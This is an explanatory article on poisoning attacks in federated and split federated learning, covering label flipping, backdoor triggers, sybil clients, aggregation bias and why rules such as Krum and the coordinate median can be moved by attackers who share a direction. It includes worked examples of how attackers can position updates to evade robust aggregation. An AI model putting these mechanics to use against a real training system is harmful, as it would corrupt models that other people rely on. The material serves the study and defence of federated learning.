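# Federated learning when malicious clients share an attack pattern: biased aggregation and debiasing training

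## How clients train a model together, and how some can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate participants, called clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own examples and sends the result, but not the examples, to a central server, which combines the results into a single global model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method's name and its standard algorithm. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training keyboards and photo apps, but much of it is private.

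The server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot directly check that a client trained on the right data. A malicious client can send back a result that makes the global model worse, or wrong in one chosen respect. When several malicious clients poison the model in the same way, their errors add up instead of cancelling, and the combined effect can look to the server like something that many clients learned honestly.

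### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights. Write $w_t$ for the weights at the start of round $t$. The server picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends all of them the same $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ examples, then trains in the ordinary way. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which a change of weights would raise the error fastest), moves the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeats this, perhaps going through its data several times. It ends with its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is the client's update. The server adds the weighted mean of the updates to the old model:

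$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

This is federated averaging, or FedAvg. (McMahan and colleagues average the clients' new weights instead of their updates, which gives the same result because every client started from $w_t$.) If three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, their updates count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the mean. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which each client reports its own example count $n_k$, so the server also has to trust the clients about how much each update should count.

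If every client took one step using all its data at once, the weighted mean would equal the step a single computer would take on their pooled data. In practice, clients take many steps before they report, which reduces communication but makes the equality only approximate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds of FedAvg. Ordinary training took 99,000 steps, each of which would need an exchange with the server.

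How much one client matters depends on the deployment. If there are hundreds of millions of phones and each round uses a few thousand, a given phone may take part once or never. If the clients are a few dozen hospitals or banks, most of them take part in every round. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among the phones but have an enormous impact among the hospitals or banks.

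Split learning is meant for devices too weak to train a whole neural network. The client runs only the first layers and sends their outputs, called smashed data, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the error, and sends back the gradient at the cut, which the client uses to update its own layers. In the original scheme, clients take turns, each starting from the previous client's weights. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) combines this with federated learning, an approach called split federated learning. All clients work in parallel, a main server trains the later layers on their smashed data, and a second server, the "fed server", applies FedAvg to the client-side layers. Clients normally send the labels with the smashed data because the main server needs them to compute the error, but one variant keeps the last layers and the labels on the client.

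### Evenly spread and skewed data

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. McMahan and colleagues divided them among 100 clients, 600 each, in two ways. In the first, they shuffled the images, so each client held roughly 60 of every digit. In the second, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, which left most clients with only two digits. A model trained on a client that has only 3s and 8s learns to label every image as a 3 or an 8, and the client's update will have little in common with one from a client that has only 0s and 1s. With ten clients per round, a small network needed 87 rounds to reach 97% accuracy on the shuffled data and 664 on the sorted data. Using all 100 clients in every round reduced these figures to 70 and 380.

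The sorted version is an extreme case of label skew, in which honest clients hold different proportions of the classes but the examples within each class look alike across clients. Clients may also write the same digit with a different slant, hold very different amounts of data, or attach different labels to the same thing in good faith, as when two people disagree about whether a sentence is positive. Such disagreement makes attackers harder to detect, because from the server's side it looks much like deliberate relabelling. Most experiments on uneven data use label skew, which researchers can produce by sorting any existing dataset. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists the real mixture of differences between clients as an open question.

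Skew matters for the study of attacks mainly because it makes an unusual update weak evidence of an attack. The client with only 3s and 8s is an outlier even though it is honest.

### Where poison enters and what it is for

Xie and Lyu (2025), in *HealSplit*, a defence for split federated learning, distinguish four places where a malicious client can interfere.

| Place | What the client alters | In symbols |
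| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | the answers attached to its training examples | $y' = (y + \delta_y) \bmod C$ |
| Inputs | the examples themselves | $x' = x + \delta_x$ |
| Smashed data | the intermediate outputs it sends to the server | $z' = g(x) + \delta_z$ |
| Weights | the trained weights, before the server combines them | $\theta' = \theta + \Delta_\theta$ |

$C$ is the number of classes and $g$ is the client's layers. With ten digits and a label shift of one, every 3 becomes a 4 and every 9 becomes a 0. Much of the literature studies a narrower version, label flipping, in which the client relabels one class (the source) as another (the target) and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker may also combine several of the four attacks. Only the other three apply to ordinary federated learning, which has no smashed data.

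Changing labels or inputs is data poisoning, and changing the weights or the update is model poisoning. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the first as indirect and the second as direct. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since poisoned data also alters the client's update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectures that model poisoning is strictly stronger but cites no proof. However, the survey also notes that many more clients may be able to corrupt data than to corrupt updates.

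Attackers also differ in aim. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to perform badly on everything. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the model's answer on chosen inputs and leave the rest intact, for instance by making an image classifier label green cars as birds. If the wrong answer appears only when the input carries a particular mark, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, the attack is called a backdoor and the mark is its trigger. Attackers can alter labels for either aim, shuffling them at random for an untargeted attack or swapping two particular labels for a targeted one.

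How visible the damage is depends on the attacker's aim. According to a taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, untargeted poisoning usually shows up in routine performance measures, and in federated learning it usually requires control of a large percentage of the clients. A targeted attack may barely lower average accuracy. A digit classifier that reads every 3 as an 8 but handles the other nine digits normally loses only about ten percentage points of accuracy on a balanced test set, and a backdoored classifier may lose none until someone presents the trigger. Some attacks fall in between, such as one that spoils the model for everyone except a small group of clients.

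### Aggregation bias

To say how far an attack has moved the combined model, one needs a point to measure from. The natural choice is the result that the honest clients would have produced alone. Let $H$ be the honest clients in a round, $\bar{u}_H$ the mean of their updates weighted by dataset size, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ whatever rule the server uses to combine updates. The aggregation bias of the round is

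$$b = \mathrm{Agg}(\{u_k\}_{k \in S_t}) - \bar{u}_H$$

The vector $b$ gives the distance and direction from the honest mean to the combined update. When there are no malicious clients, $b$ is exactly zero under FedAvg but can be nonzero under other rules. For example, a server that takes the median of the updates will generally miss the honest mean even when every client is honest, because the median and mean usually differ. Operators of real systems can't compute $b$ because they don't know which clients belong to $H$, but researchers can compute it in experiments where they planted the attackers themselves.

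Xie and Lyu are referring to this kind of distortion when they write that malicious clients "often employ similar attack patterns" and that the resulting biased training disrupts aggregation. "Bias" has two other meanings in federated learning that are easily confused with this one. Social bias means that a model serves some groups of people worse than others, often because they are scarce in the training data. Participation bias means that some people contribute to training more than others. Phones typically train while charging, so people on night shifts may take part at unusual hours or in unusual proportions, and if the server keeps the fastest replies, owners of new phones count for more. Both problems can occur when every client is honest. They shift $\bar{u}_H$ away from what the whole population would want, whereas aggregation bias is the distance from $\bar{u}_H$. Reducing aggregation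 bias can make these problems worse, because a server that discards updates far from the median to exclude attackers may also discard updates from people with rare but genuine data.

### How closely malicious clients act together

Suppose the same malware infects many phones and relabels the same class on each. The phones never communicate with each other, but they all follow the same instructions. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) call such attackers non-collusive and build a model-poisoning attack on that basis. The phones' updates will differ because each phone has its own data, but the poisoned part of each update comes from the same attack.

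Attackers who cooperate more closely submit more similar updates. One attacker can compute a poisoned update and share it with the others, and all of them submit it, either unchanged or with slight variations. This is hard to coordinate if the clients are real devices. Mouri and colleagues point out that earlier attacks typically needed about 20% of all clients, which in a population of a million means keeping 200,000 devices in contact. Coordination is much easier if one person registers many client identities, known as sybils, and runs them all.

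Attackers can also divide the work among clients. In most early backdoor attacks on federated learning, every compromised client used the same trigger, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023). The distributed backdoor attack instead splits the trigger into pieces. Each client poisons its data with one piece, and the attacker presents the whole trigger at test time. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, also includes cases in which clients coordinate their roles, updates or targets without splitting a trigger. According to *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025), this approach appeals to attackers because each contribution can look benign while together they plant the backdoor.

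How much malicious clients coordinate does not reliably predict how similar their updates look. Clients that carefully plan separate roles can send updates that differ from one another, while clients that have never communicated may push the model in nearly the same direction. The usual classification does not capture this, because it groups attackers by whether they can coordinate within a round, across rounds or not at all. The broader term "shared attack pattern" covers any group of malicious clients that poison in the same way, whether or not they communicate.

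### What defences take for granted

Nearly all the work on malicious clients assumes that the server is honest. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) justifies this assumption for split learning on the grounds that the operator's reputation depends on a good model, and that the operator is identifiable and accountable while the clients are mostly anonymous devices. These reasons also apply to federated learning. In line with earlier work, *SafeSplit* also assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. Some limit of this kind is hard to avoid, because if the malicious clients were the majority and agreed with one another, a server with no outside information would have no way to tell which group was honest. Attackers can usually see the global model, since the server sends it to every participant.

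NIST calls poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker must control part of the training process. The cases it documents involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, which were all continuously updated but not federated.

Another assumption is that the server can inspect each client's update, which may well be false in deployed systems. An update can reveal private information, such as which words a person has typed. FedAvg needs only the sum of the updates, so secure aggregation hides the individual ones. In the simplest protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients have the values 5 and 7, their secret is 40, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first sends 45 and the second sends 67 (7 minus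 40, wrapped around). The server learns nothing from either number alone, but they add up to 112, which wraps around to 12, the correct sum. The full protocol does this for vectors with a million or more entries and still works if up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

The masks hide malicious clients' updates as well as honest ones. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) states that secure aggregation does not by itself prevent poisoning, and a server that sees only a sum cannot take a median of the updates or check which of them resemble each other. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions two partial workarounds, PEAR, which computes similarities between encrypted updates, and FedGT, which tests clients in groups. Cryptographic proofs can also show that each hidden update stays below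 a size limit. This caps how far any one client can move the average, but it does not show whether twenty clients are all pushing it in the same direction.

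## Why a shared attack direction moves the average

Xie and Lyu rely on earlier work for the claim that similar attack patterns bias the combined model, and they do not derive it. For plain averaging, the derivation is short and also gives the size of the bias.

### Deviations that cancel and deviations that add up

Suppose that $n$ clients count equally in the mean and that a set $M$ of them, $m$ in number, is malicious. Write each malicious update as the honest mean plus a deviation, $u_k = \bar{u}_H + e_k$. The honest updates average to $\bar{u}_H$ by definition, so only the malicious deviations remain in the aggregation bias:

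$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in M} e_k$$

How long this vector is depends on the angles between the deviations. Let every deviation have length $d$ and let every pair have the same cosine $c$, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Multiplying the sum by itself gives $m$ terms of size $d^2$ and $m(m-1)$ cross terms of size $c\,d^2$, so

$$\|b\| = \frac{d}{n}\sqrt{m + m(m-1)\,c}$$

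With 100 clients and $d = 1$, the mean shifts by these amounts:

| Cosine between deviations | 20 malicious clients | 40 malicious clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.286 |
| 1 (identical) | 0.200 | 0.400 |

Twenty attackers who all push in the same direction move the mean more than four times as far as twenty whose errors are unrelated. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the shift if they share a direction, but increases it by only about 40% if their errors are unrelated.

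One can think of each deviation as a part that all the attackers share, of length $d\sqrt{c}$, plus a part of its own. The private parts point every which way and mostly cancel. The shared part survives at full strength, scaled only by the attackers' share of the clients, $m/n$. With twenty attackers, it outweighs the private parts once the cosine passes about 0.05, so attackers don't need to look alike to benefit from a common aim. (In a model with millions of weights, two directions picked at random are almost exactly at right angles, so even a cosine of 0.1 is a sign of something in common.)

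The shift is largest when $c = 1$, where it equals $(m/n)\,d$. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove a bound of the same form for training with the plain mean: the lasting error grows with the square of the product of the poisoned fraction and the largest deviation.

If 80 honest updates of length 1 pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have length $\sqrt{80}$, or about 9, while the sum of 20 identical malicious updates of length 1 would have length 20. Real honest clients are learning the same task, so their updates agree more than this, but label skew spreads them out. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) accordingly finds that a coordinated backdoor needs fewer compromised clients when the honest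 clients' data are more diverse. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) observes that an attack also partly cancels itself out when its direction changes from round to round.

### Clients that flip the same class

When attackers all copy one update, the cosine similarity between their updates is 1. Label flippers' updates point in nearly the same direction without any copying because of how a client's gradient is formed.

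Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, sort a client's examples by class. The client's gradient is the average over all its examples, so it equals the average gradient of each class, weighted by that class's share of the client's data. If a client has enough examples of a class, and the class looks alike everywhere, its own class average will be close to the average over all clients. This gives

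$$g_k \approx \sum_{y=1}^{C} p_{k,y}\,\mu_y$$

where $p_{k,y}$ is the proportion of class $y$ in client $k$'s data and $\mu_y$ is the gradient of class $y$ over everyone's data. Under pure label skew, honest clients differ only in the proportions. The approximation gets worse if, say, one client's users write their 3s with an unusual slant.

A client that relabels source class $s$ as target class $t$ changes one term of this sum. Where an honest client would contribute $p_{k,s}\,\mu_s$, the flipper contributes $p_{k,s}\,\mu_{s \to t}$, the gradient of the same images with the false label. Its update therefore contains an extra

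$$p_{k,s}\,(\mu_{s \to t} - \mu_s)$$

The bracket is the same for every client that flips $s$ to $t$, so they all push the model in the same direction. If 3s make up 30% of one flipper's data and 10% of another's, the first flipper's push is three times as large. Ordinary label skew also moves each flipper's update away from the honest mean. These deviations lower the cosine similarity between the flippers' updates but, unlike the shared push, tend to average out.

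In the last layer of a classifier, the bracket has a simple form. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example's label. The gradient of this loss at each output is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the output is the label's. Flipping the label doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient changes by +1 at the source output, by −1 at the target output and by 0 elsewhere. To get the change in the gradient for each output's weights, these values are multiplied by the features that the earlier layers extracted from the image. Since training moves against the gradient, the target class's weights move towards the features of source images, and the source class's weights move away from them.

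*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that an attack can be hard to see in a client's complete update. In one experiment, a client trained a large image classifier on its CIFAR-10 photographs with correct labels, then trained it again with its cats labelled as dogs. The angle between the two complete updates was only 0.41 degrees, but the angle between the gradients for the cat and dog outputs was 115 degrees. Across clients, the attackers' gradients for those two outputs also formed a tighter cluster than the honest clients' gradients.

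### The majority within a class

How far can flippers push before the model changes its answer? Suppose that $h$ honest clients and $m$ flippers hold equal amounts of the source class, and that the model cannot tell their images apart. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the false label, with the rest going to the true one. The average loss on these images is

$$L(q) = -\frac{h\log(1-q) + m\log q}{m+h}$$

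Setting the derivative to zero gives $hq = m(1-q)$, and hence

$$q = \frac{m}{m+h}$$

The two sides of the first equation are opposing pushes on the model. Each honest client pushes against the flipped label with strength $q$, and each flipper pushes toward it with strength $1-q$, so the flippers' push weakens as the model moves toward the flipped label. Training settles where the pushes balance. The model outputs the more probable label, so its answer changes from true to false when $m$ exceeds $h$.

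Clients without examples of the source class don't enter this calculation and affect the result only indirectly, through weights that the classes share. If only four honest clients in a federation of 100 have examples of a rare class, five label-flipping clients are enough to outweigh them, even though 95% of all clients are honest.

Spreading a class evenly over the honest clients gives only limited protection, because an attacker can choose what data its clients hold. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments with shuffled MNIST digits, each of the 100 clients has 600 images, about 60 of them 1s. If ten clients instead filled their datasets with relabelled 1s, they would contribute 6,000 false examples against about 5,400 true ones from the other ninety. The attacker would not need 6,000 different images, since its clients can copy the ones they have.

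*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), which introduced the FoolsGold defence, opens with an experiment that comes close to these assumptions. Ten honest clients, each holding images of a single MNIST digit, trained a one-layer classifier for 3,000 rounds. In every round, each client took one step on 50 random examples. The attacker then added sybils that held 1s labelled as 7s.

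| Sybils | 1s classified as 7s | Accuracy on 1s | Accuracy on the other digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0% | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.8% |

With one sybil and one honest client holding 1s, the formula gives the false label a probability of one half. Small differences between images then decide each case, and the classifier gave about a third of the 1s the false label. With two sybils among the twelve clients, the probability rises to two thirds, and the classifier no longer recognised any 1s. Fung and colleagues also conclude that an attacker must exert more influence on the class than all the honest clients who hold it.

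This case was easy for the attacker because each digit had only one honest client. It also does not separate the two explanations very well, because adding a sybil raised both the attackers' share of all clients and their share of the 1s.

### Separating the share of clients from the share of the class

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) used FedAvg to train a classifier of hand-drawn sketches across ten clients for 50 rounds. The malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts. The researchers chose the attackers at random for each run. Because the data were skewed, a larger group of attackers did not always hold more circles, and the five attackers in one run held far fewer than the three in another.

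| Malicious clients (of 10) | Share of all training circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

Five attackers with half the total weight in the average had no measurable effect, while three attackers who held most of the circles had some success. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain, as above, that FedAvg approximately minimises the loss on everyone's pooled data, which favours labelling circles "donut" only when most of the pooled circles carry that label.

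The run with three attackers does not fit the threshold neatly. With 64% of the circles relabelled, the model should eventually call most circles donuts, but after 50 rounds it did so for only one in eight. The rate was still rising slowly, from 11.8% at round 40. The setup probably made the model hard to change. The classifier was already about 98% accurate when training began, the clients could change only its last layer, and 403 of the 500 test circles had been in the original training data. The clients' own sketches were also difficult for the original classifier to recognise, so what the model learned from them may not have carried over to ordinary circles. Each row is a single run.

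The results in *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) depart in the other direction, with clients that flip labels doing serious damage while still in the minority. The malicious clients swap the labels of the ten classes in pairs, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on. On moderately skewed CIFAR-10 data with 20 clients, FedAvg reached 74.3% accuracy when 10% of the clients were malicious, 61.0% at 30% and 44.2% at 40%. At 40%, the model assigned about a third of the test images to the class paired with the correct one.

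Skew can't be the main cause, though it might have given the attackers a majority in some classes. The results were much the same on evenly spread data, where the attackers held about 40% of every class. On evenly spread MNIST digits, the model classified 49% of the test images as the partner digit. That is the result expected from a tie between the true digit and its partner, but the formula predicts a tie only when half of the examples are false.

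A likely cause is the amount of local training. The formula assumes that the clients jointly minimise the pooled loss, which is a good description when they take one small step at a time, as in Fung and colleagues' experiment. But Rahman and colleagues had each client go through its data three times per round. While the model is still mostly right, its errors are large on a flipper's relabelled images and small on an honest client's images, so the flipper may change the model more before sending its update. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* reports a difference of this kind in its cat and dog experiment, where the part of the flipped gradient belonging to those two outputs was nearly three times as long as the same part of the honest one (64.4 against 23.4). If flippers do change the model more, 40% of the clients could easily outweigh the other 60%. Neither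 paper tests this explanation directly.

It would also fit the result when the attackers relabelled only a random half of their examples in each round. FedAvg kept 71.9% accuracy with 40% of the clients malicious. The false labels made up only a fifth of the pooled data, and each attacker's true labels counteracted its false ones before its update reached the server.

Honest clients hold no images with a backdoor's trigger, so they have no examples that directly contradict the false label, and the attackers don't need a majority within the class. When Perifanis and Pavlidis had the same three clients plant a small white pattern in the corner of some of their sketches, the poisoned sketches made up 6.8% of all training data and the trigger worked on 21.9% of test images. Here the success rate did rise steadily with the number of attackers, and it was 31.3% with five attackers and 10% of the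 data poisoned.

These experiments vary how many clients attack and how much they poison, but not how similar the attackers' updates are. The effect of similarity on the mean follows from arithmetic. How quickly a given shift in the mean causes wrong answers depends on the model, its starting point and the length of local training. The opposite departures in the sketch and CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that this speed varies a lot.

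### Why overall accuracy hides the attack

The sketch experiment confirms that flipping one class lowers accuracy by no more than about that class's share of the test set. Circles made up 10% of the sketches, so when all ten clients were malicious and 97.8% of circles were classified as donuts, the expected drop in accuracy was 9.78 percentage points. The measured drop was 9.70. With three attackers, accuracy fell by 1.14 points, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. In a task with 100 equally common classes, misclassifying every example of one class would lower accuracy by one point.

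Accuracy on the other classes falls little because their terms in the gradient are unchanged. Flippers train normally on their remaining examples, so they contribute honest data for those classes. Although Fung and colleagues' sybils held nothing but relabelled 1s, accuracy on the other nine digits fell by only 1.4 points, while the model stopped recognising 1s. Rahman and colleagues' attackers were much easier to notice because they swapped all ten classes at once. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose a single flip, but the server needs its own correctly labelled examples to do that.

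## Why robust aggregation rules can be moved too

Under FedAvg, a single malicious client that knows what the others will send can make the combined update anything it likes. It sends the difference between the sum it wants and the sum of the other updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same holds for any fixed weighting of the clients, as long as no weight is zero. Robust aggregation rules replace the mean to stop extreme updates from controlling the result, but they are weaker against several moderate updates that all err in the same direction.

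### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, picks one client's update and discards the rest. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. For each update $u_i$ it finds the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it, a set $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

The update with the lowest score wins. The rule needs $n > 2f+2$.

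Blanchard and colleagues first consider a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Two attackers can defeat it together. One sends an update remote enough to pull the average of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends an update exactly at that average, which the rule then picks. Krum avoids this by counting only the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours, so the remote update doesn't affect the other updates' scores.

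The other two rules treat each weight of the model separately. The coordinate median takes the middle of the clients' values for that weight. The trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, then averages the rest. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) worked out how fast models learn under each rule.

### Four attackers, scattered and together

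Suppose the model has a single weight and seven honest clients send the values 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, whose mean is 6. Four attackers join them, so $n = 11$ and $f = 4$. Krum then compares each value with its five nearest neighbours, and the trimmed mean drops the four lowest and four highest values.

| Attackers' values | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −30, −15, 27, 42 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4, 6 or 8 (tied) |
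| 15, 15, 15, 15 | 9.3 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 1000, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 367.5 | 10 | 10 | 4, 6 or 8 (tied) |

The scattered values cancel by design: two lie on each side of the honest values, and their mean is 6. Krum gives 4, 6 and 8 the same score of 76. (For 6, the squared distances are 4, 4, 16, 16 and 36.)

The attackers at 15 are much closer to the honest mean than any of the scattered ones, yet they move all four rules. The mean shifts by the attackers' share of the clients times their distance from the honest mean, which is 4/11 of 9, or about 3.3. The median moves two places up the list of honest values because all four attackers are above it. Krum does worst because an attacker has the lowest score. Each attacker's five nearest neighbours are the other three attackers, at distance zero, and the honest values 12 and 10, so its score is 9 + 25 = 34. The best honest value, 12, scores 40,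 and four of its five nearest neighbours are attackers. The plain mean has the smallest aggregation bias of the four rules.

At 1000, by contrast, the robust rules work as intended. Each attacker has only three others beside it, so at least two of its five nearest neighbours are distant honest clients, which make its score too high for Krum to pick it. An attack on Krum therefore does the most damage from a moderate distance. If the four attackers move together from 15 to 17, Krum still picks their value, with a score of 74. At 18 their score rises to 100, and Krum picks an honest value instead.

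Krum favors updates that are close to one another, so it fails when the attackers are closer to one another than the honest clients are. The median and the trimmed mean are less sensitive to closeness. Attackers at 15, 27, 42 and 60 would also move both of them to 10, while Krum would ignore all four. These two rules fail when the attackers are on the same side of the honest values. In a model with millions of weights, attackers with unrelated errors will fall on both sides for most weights and largely cancel, but attackers who push in a shared direction will be on the same side for many weights.

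### What happens when honest clients differ

The original guarantees for these rules assume that honest clients are nearly interchangeable. Blanchard and colleagues treat honest updates as independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and their proof also requires these draws to be close together. With 11 clients and 4 attackers, the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient must be less than about 6% of the gradient's length. In the example above, the honest values typically lie 4 away from a mean of 6, or 67% of the mean, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

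*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a guarantee for a slightly adapted Krum that doesn't require that condition. The squared error is at most $\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. In the example, $\kappa$ is 14 and the bound allows an error of almost 15. The adapted rule counts one more neighbour than the original and would pick 12 instead of 15. The value 12 comes from an honest client, but its error of 6 is still nearly twice the error of the plain mean.

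Yin and colleagues also assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, so honest gradients differ only by sampling noise, which shrinks as clients collect more data. For strongly convex losses, the part of the error due to attackers is roughly proportional to $\delta/\sqrt{N}$, where $\delta$ is the malicious fraction and $N$ is the number of examples per client. Increasing $N$ from 100 to 10,000 makes this part ten times smaller, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate.

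Label skew breaks this argument, because clients with different classes send different gradients however many examples they hold. One of the two consequences Bao and He (2022) identify in *BOBA* is that the honest updates spread out, which gives attackers more room. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *GuardFed* that natural differences between clients hide small malicious changes from defences that look for outliers.

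The other consequence is bias even without attackers. Suppose four honest clients send 0 and three send 10. The mean is 4.3, but the median is 0, and Krum also chooses 0 if the server allows for two attackers. If the two groups hold different classes, the model trains only on the larger group's class and, as Bao and He point out, eventually assigns every example to it.

Bao and He's own rule, BOBA, uses the fact that under pure label skew an honest gradient is a mixture of class gradients. With ten classes, the honest gradients lie close to a nine-dimensional surface, whatever the size of the model. BOBA fits that surface, projects every update onto it, and uses a few labelled examples on the server to estimate each client's class proportions. It then discards clients whose estimated proportions are strongly negative, since no real dataset could produce them. Some error remains because an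 attacker can imitate an honest client with an unusual mix of classes. Bao and He show that the unavoidable part of this error grows in proportion to the fraction of malicious clients.

### A limit that applies to every rule

Peng and colleagues measure a rule by comparing its error with the spread of the honest updates. They call a rule $\rho$-robust if, whatever the malicious clients send,

$$\|\mathrm{Agg}(\{u_k\}) - \bar{u}_H\| \le \rho \cdot \max_{k \in H} \|u_k - \bar{u}_H\|$$

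with all clients counting equally. The left side is the length of the aggregation bias, and the maximum on the right is the distance from the honest mean to the farthest honest update. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the rule never errs by more than half that distance. The plain mean is not $\rho$-robust for any $\rho$, since one attacker can move it without limit.

No rule can make $\rho$ arbitrarily small. If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients is malicious, Peng and colleagues prove that a $\rho$-robust rule exists only if $\delta < 1/2$ and

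$$\rho \ge \min\left\{\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta},\ 1\right\}$$

A case with ten clients, two of them malicious, shows where this comes from. The server receives eight 0s and two 1s. If the attackers sent the 1s, every honest value is 0, so the right side of the definition is zero and the rule has to return 0. But the attackers may have sent two of the 0s instead. The honest values are then six 0s and two 1s, with mean 0.25. The rule still returns 0, because the server received the same numbers, and is off by 0.25. The farthest honest value is 0.75 from the mean, so the error is a third of that distance, which matches the formula's 0.2/0.6.

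With 30% malicious clients the limit is 0.75, and from one third upwards it is 1.

### Why false labels do bounded harm

The argument for robust rules depends on attackers being able to send any update. A client that falsifies only its labels and otherwise follows the protocol can't make its gradient arbitrarily large, because flipping a label changes the last layer's gradient by only +1 at one output and −1 at another, times the image's features.

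Peng and colleagues define $A$ as the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the mean honest gradient. For softmax regression, a single-layer classifier, they prove that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt{K}$ times the largest norm of any client's average image, where $K$ is the number of classes and each image is a vector of pixel values. The bound holds no matter which labels the attacker changes or how many. They don't prove a bound for neural networks, but $A$ also stayed bounded when they measured it while training them.

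The corresponding quantity for honest clients is $\xi$, the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean, which grows with label skew. If nine honest clients each hold one digit that nobody else has, $\xi$ is at least 0.8 times the length of the largest average image among them. $A$ can therefore exceed $\xi$ by at most a constant factor if images are similarly bright across clients. In the experiments the two were close, so a client with false labels was hardly further from the average than an honest client with an unusual class.

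### When the plain mean does better

An attacker keeps training from settling exactly at the honest clients' optimum. Peng and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over training, which would approach zero in an ideal run. The part that never goes away is at most of order $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a $\rho$-robust rule and at most of order $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean under label poisoning.

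The bound for robust rules depends on how much the honest clients differ from each other, while the bound for the mean depends on how far the attackers are from them. Suppose the honest values in the eleven-value example are spaced twice as far apart, at 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 24, and the attackers stay 9 above the honest mean, which puts them at 21. The mean still shifts by 3.3, but the median's shift doubles to 8, from 12 to 20.

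Peng and colleagues compare the mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping and FABA. Centred clipping shortens any update too far from a starting guess, then averages the updates. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average of those that remain. The table gives the leading error terms, in units of $\xi^2$ and without constants, for strongly skewed data, where $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order.

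| Rule | Error term | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $\delta^2$ | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.25 | 9.00 |
| Lower bound for any rule | $\delta^2$ | 0.04 | 0.09 |

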